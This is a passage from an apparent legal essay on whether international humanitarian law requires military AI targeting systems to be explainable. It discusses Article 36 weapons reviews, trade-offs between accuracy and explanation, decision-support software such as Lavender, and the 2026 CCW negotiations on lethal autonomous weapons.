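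Wood would rather pair each system with a trained handler who knows how it tends to behave, much as a soldier works with a combat dog. A dog's handler can usually predict what it will do and recognise situations in which it may misbehave, without being able to read its mind. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood's dog sniffs in at least six ways that Wood can tell apart but a stranger could not, even with a written description.

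The comparison shows that people can use something opaque responsibly. It is weaker as an argument that reasons are unimportant, because Wood recognises why Buddy is sniffing and says that the reason affects what the owner should do. A dog that smells food needs a lead, while a dog looking for a toilet needs a patch of grass. Wood therefore has an explanation, though it comes from his familiarity with Buddy rather than from the dog itself.

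It is also uncertain whether anyone could become this familiar with targeting software. A handler sees almost at once when a dog has gone for the wrong person, but an analyst who approves a strike on a distant building may never find out who was inside, so thousands of approvals may teach very little. A dog works in one place at a time, whereas software can propose targets across a whole city. An update can also change a system's behaviour overnight and leave its operator's experience out of date. Wood acknowledges that animals and AI differ in many ways and that the law has a gap on animal combatants, so the comparison cannot settle what the law requires of machines. It works best for a weapon that one crew trains with for months and watches in action, and worst for decision-support software that produces long lists of names.

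### When the more accurate system explains less

Kwik and Van Engers concede that making a system easier to interpret can reduce its performance, and that this is awkward if better performance would save more lives. They leave the right balance between interpretability and performance to further debate.

Suppose two systems each nominate 1,000 people as fighters. The opaque system wrongly marks 20 civilians and the explainable one wrongly marks 50. If no one catches the opaque system's errors, the explainable system leaves fewer civilians on the list only if its explanations let analysts catch more than 30 of its 50 errors.

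That comparison favours the explainable system most, because it assumes that no one catches the opaque system's errors. Analysts can also check the opaque system's nominations against fresh footage. If they catch a quarter of its errors, 15 civilians remain wrongly marked, and analysts using the explainable system must catch more than 70 per cent of its errors to do better. If they catch half, that threshold rises to more than 80 per cent. But if the explainable system wrongly marked only 22 civilians, and no one caught the opaque system's errors, analysts would need to catch just over 9 per cent. The case for accepting a less accurate system in return for explanations is therefore strong when the loss of accuracy is small, but weakens as the loss grows.

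The count of civilians leaves out the real fighters whom analysts might reject. The explainable system in the first example marks 950 real fighters, and if its explanations led analysts to reject one in ten, the force would lose 95 lawful targets. Since feasibility takes military considerations into account, a force could cite that loss as a reason not to use the system.

A duty always to choose the explainable system could conflict with existing duties. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. Strictly, harm to a civilian mistaken for a fighter is not incidental, because that civilian is the target of the attack. But on Wolf's reading of the duty to verify, a force must also consider whichever method wrongly marks fewer civilians. If analysts caught only half of the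 explainable system's 50 errors, 25 civilians would still be wrongly marked, compared with 20 for the opaque system without any checking. Existing law would then favour the opaque system, unless the force had another feasible way to reduce the errors.

A force might instead keep the opaque system and add an explanation tool, but Wood warns that explanations could make people overconfident. They might assume that anyone with general training can run the system, or treat explainability as a formality. In the example, analysts who check the opaque system carefully might catch 8 of its 20 errors, leaving 12 civilians on the list. If plausible explanations made them less careful and they caught only 5, the list would still include 15 civilians.

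Wood argues that this danger exists but does not test it on users. Kwik and Van Engers cite research in which explanations made people more willing to trust and use a system, but that does not show that people become better at spotting its mistakes. An analyst who trusts the software more may approve more of its errors. To test whether explanations help analysts spot mistakes, a force would have to give trained analysts the same nominations with and without explanations, under realistic time pressure. Some of the nominations would have to be wrong but come with a convincing reason. The force would then count the civilians whom the analysts cleared and the fighters they wrongly let go.

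## What weapons reviews and state commitments require

A force could run such a test before it fields the software, and the weapons review is an obvious time to do so for states bound by Article 36. The reviewer must determine whether using the system would break international law in some or all circumstances. If nobody can determine that for an opaque system without an explanation, existing law requires one, at least before the system enters service.

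### What a reviewer has to determine

According to Buchan, the reviewer first asks whether Article 36 covers the item, then whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, and finally whether its use would break a general rule such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The reviewer has to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every way a soldier might misuse it.

The general rules are the hardest for a reviewer to apply, because whether an attack complies with them usually depends on facts that only the commander will have. The reviewer can still find out whether a system makes those rules harder to obey, and can attach conditions to its approval. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather.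 The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it did well.

Nobody in this example has to know why the vehicle performs worse in the rain. But Buchan also warns that, without a sound technical explanation, a system's compliance with the law in tests "may be more luck than judgement".

More testing removes some of that luck. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. But the calculation holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so a tester who ran all 3,000 in a desert would learn little about the system's error rate in a port.

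Buchan gives other reasons to distrust a good test record. Developers may have trained the system on incomplete or biased data. A system that keeps learning after deployment may start to behave in ways that no tester saw. An enemy may also disguise objects, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. An explanation might reveal that a network relies on a cue that an enemy can easily fake, but an explanation of a system that keeps learning could soon be out of date.

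Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that engineers struggle to apply formal verification methods to probabilistic systems. They therefore rely mainly on simulations and operational tests, which show only part of how a system behaves. If they also lack an explanation of how the system turns inputs into outputs, they may not know where to look for failures.

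### Whether a missing explanation means refusal

Buchan places a heavy burden on technical experts, who have to satisfy reviewers that AI systems are "explainable, predictable, and secure". Under Buchan's approach, a system that the experts cannot explain may still be approved, but with limits on its use. The reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive purposes or to stable and predictable surroundings, or insist on direct human control throughout. The reviewer may refuse approval if such limits are technically impossible or prove inadequate.

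This makes an explanation one form of evidence, which fits a provision that requires a conclusion but leaves the method to the state. Sometimes it may be the only sufficient evidence. Suppose a state wants to use target-recognition software in an enemy-held city. It cannot test the software there, and all its data come from another country. If nobody can tell which features the software relies on, the reviewer has little basis for concluding that it will distinguish soldiers from civilians in that city. The same reviewer might approve a similar system on test results alone if its task were to defend a ship against missiles on the open sea.

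Other legal writers argue that military AI should generally give explanations people can understand, both to ease worries about black boxes and to help states meet their obligations. Those who want explanations in order to check for bias may ask for them only where possible. A duty with that exception would not keep opaque systems out of service, because their developers could say that no explanation was possible.

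A weapon system is harder to review when the state has bought it. According to Buchan, the purchasing state must do its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's or another state's view of the weapon's legality. If the seller treats the model as a trade secret, the reviewer may understand it no better than if no explanation existed.

Updates create a similar problem. Buchan thinks a state must repeat its review only after a material change, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life cycle. Retraining a network on new data may leave its official function unchanged but alter the features it relies on. The state will not know whether that change was material unless it can see those features or repeats its tests after every update.

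### Software that only proposes targets

Autonomous weapons clearly need a review. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a SIPRI report by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), finds it less clear whether decision-support systems do. Buchan argues that many of them are "means of warfare", which include non-weapon equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. This would cover Lavender and the Gospel, because they help operators identify what to attack even though humans make the final decision, but not software that maps terrain or helps a warship navigate. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC reaches a similar result by treating software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how weapons are used as a method.

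Buchan's argument is persuasive because a program that draws up target lists can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance system does. State practice is narrower in at least one important case, the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Software that proposes targets would therefore not be reviewed unless it counted as part of a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would count a targeting sensor as part of a weapon if it were a critical component of a missile system. A program that sends a list of buildings to a planning staff is much less directly connected to the missile.

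In September 2026, UN experts adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems that could subject more software to weapons reviews. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that, read literally, the new definition might include sensors and analytical software merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36, though Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

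Blanchard and Bruun see the main concern with an autonomous weapon as whether users can foresee and control its effects. For decision-support software, they ask how far people may rely on its outputs when making legal assessments. A review of such software would also have to answer this question. Reviewers could not do so from error rates alone and would need evidence from tests on the officers who use the software.

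A reviewer can see some legal dangers in a system's purpose, regardless of how its algorithm works. Israel's Where's Daddy? system, for example, tracks people on a target list to their homes, where families and neighbours are likely to be. Buchan argues that a review must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate before each attack.

### Which states have to hold reviews

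Any duty to explain that depends on Article 36 binds only the states that Article 36 binds. Buchan sets out the case for treating Article 36 as customary law. Most states have joined Additional Protocol I, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 contained a similar duty. But when almost every state has joined a treaty, few are left outside it whose practice could show whether states accept the rule independently of the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, and it makes the practice of those few states especially important.

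Buchan knows of only two states outside Additional Protocol I that review weapons, and neither gives much support to the claim that customary law requires reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

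Buchan finds a firmer basis in the duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, which appears in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions and is also customary law. In Buchan's view, this duty obliges every state to check a weapon before fielding it. It is narrower than Article 36, which applies from the time a state first studies a weapon and covers the rest of international law as well as IHL. It would still address the main worry about opaque systems, that a force might send one into battle without knowing whether it can distinguish civilians from fighters.

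Poor compliance is a bigger weakness. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, which suggests that most parties to the treaty ignore the duty. States that do hold reviews usually keep them secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how rigorous the reviews are or whether reviewers ever reject a system because nobody can explain it. This secrecy also makes it hard to argue that a customary duty to explain has developed from the reviews.

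### Dustin Lewis's sixteen elements

With so little practice to go on, Dustin Lewis, then at Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict, offered reviewers a list of things to consider. In a 2019 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Lewis named 16 "elements or properties" that a review of military AI might assess. Five of them bear most directly on understanding a system:

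- Explainability, meaning whether people will still be able to explain a use of the weapon.
- Reconstructability, or whether people can piece together the system's inputs, functions and outputs, and who adopted them, well enough for a court to examine what happened.
- Proxies, where the reviewer asks whether the software may use one characteristic as a stand-in for another that matters legally.
- Representations, which are the configurations of the models and their features.
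- Dependencies within and between the software's components.

The other eleven include bias, human intent and knowledge, and a danger Lewis calls normative inversion. This happens when software in effect treats everyone as open to attack, which reverses the presumption that people are civilians.

Lewis applies explainability to "an employment" of the weapon, which is broader than the workings of an algorithm. A commander might fully explain an attack with the drone footage, the estimate of civilian harm and the reasons for striking that night, even if nobody could say why the software first proposed the target. Reconstructability is a stricter requirement for the software, because someone must have recorded its inputs and outputs.

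Lewis offered the list as suggestions and wrote that including an element did not imply that international law does, or does not, already oblige states to consider it. Lewis reads the review duty as an expectation that states will examine a weapon's legality carefully before developing or adopting it, and notes that states disagree over some of the rules to apply. A reviewer who never asked about explainability would be ignoring Lewis's advice but not necessarily breaking the law.

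In later work, Lewis comes closer to a claim about existing law. Blanchard and Bruun cite *Exercising cognitive agency*, a 2025 paper by Lewis and H. Sweeny for the same Harvard programme, as one source for the widely held view that people must be able to reasonably foresee and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. That view does not require a reason for each output.

### What states have committed themselves to

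NATO came close to an express commitment in its first AI strategy, in 2021. According to Sullivan's Lieber Institute essay, the strategy included a principle called "Explainability and Traceability", which required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" leaves open who must understand what. NATO's revised strategy reaffirmed the principles but, according to Sullivan, set no goals for achieving explainability.

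The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is weaker still. It is not legally binding, and Sullivan found no mention of explainability in it. Its signatories pledge to develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable". Sullivan objects that this pledge covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. An auditor could inspect every training image and design document used to build a neural network without learning why it marked a particular house as a target.

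These texts do not change what an Article 36 reviewer has to decide either. Buchan says the review tests a weapon against the international law that binds the state, not against principles of responsible AI use. A NATO member could therefore lawfully approve a system that does not meet the alliance's principle. The texts show that many governments regard understandable AI as good policy, but a rule of customary law would exist only if they regarded it as a legal duty.

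The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have come closer to legal language. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The draft contains no duty to explain. It provides only that states "should" ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". Such an interface could be clear to an operator even if the network behind it remained opaque.

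The draft of July 2026 went further. Paragraph 39(c) of the draft required the operation and functioning of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report as a basis for negotiations but complained that it did not fully reflect the progress made. The report offers elements for a possible instrument, so no clause in it binds a state by itself.

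The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with those elements. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a stronger outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

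### New law, or old law spelled out

People who propose an express duty to explain seem to concede that none exists. The campaign group Article 36 expects its proposed explicability requirement to prohibit certain ways for systems to function. If existing law already prohibited them, the new requirement would add little. In 2021 the ICRC likewise recommended new binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch asks states to require explainability in all military AI systems. Major military powers resist binding rules, which also makes it difficult to claim that states in general already accept a duty to explain.

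But treaties often repeat existing law. The UN draft of December 2025, for example, prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, although such attacks are already illegal with any weapon. It also lists weapons reviews among the measures states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 already obliges most states to hold them. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked negotiators to delete that phrase so that the listed measures could become legal requirements. A measure's place in the draft is therefore poor evidence of whether it is new.

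The ICRC's working paper gives the second reading its best support. In it, the ICRC separately lists the additions it thinks would go beyond existing law, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and does not include explainability. It argues that paragraph 39(c), together with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, "reflects and operationalizes" the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Human Rights Watch makes a related argument about decision-support software, that operators cannot comply with distinction and proportionality if they cannot see that the software's inferences are unreliable.

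Both arguments derive the need for explanations from another duty, either to foresee effects or to recognise unreliable information, so they can establish that need only where the other duty can't be met without explanations. Suppose a state cannot explain an autonomous weapon but has tested it thoroughly, restricts it to warships on the open sea, and can anticipate and limit its effects. The state would comply with the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks but could break a separate duty of explainability. That duty would be new law for this weapon, but it would spell out what the law already implies for a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee without an explanation.

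The future rule could still matter before it binds anyone. Buchan notes that some states consider likely legal developments when they review weapons, probably to avoid paying for weapons they may soon have to abandon. A ministry choosing between two systems for the 2030s might prefer the explainable one for that reason alone.

The Geneva talks may have less effect on software that already proposes targets, because they concern weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision-support systems. States held informal UN exchanges on military AI more broadly in June 2026. A program like the Gospel, which sends its proposals to a human analyst, could remain outside a binding duty to explain unless negotiators widen the scope of the talks or adopt the broad reading of "components" that Sari describes.
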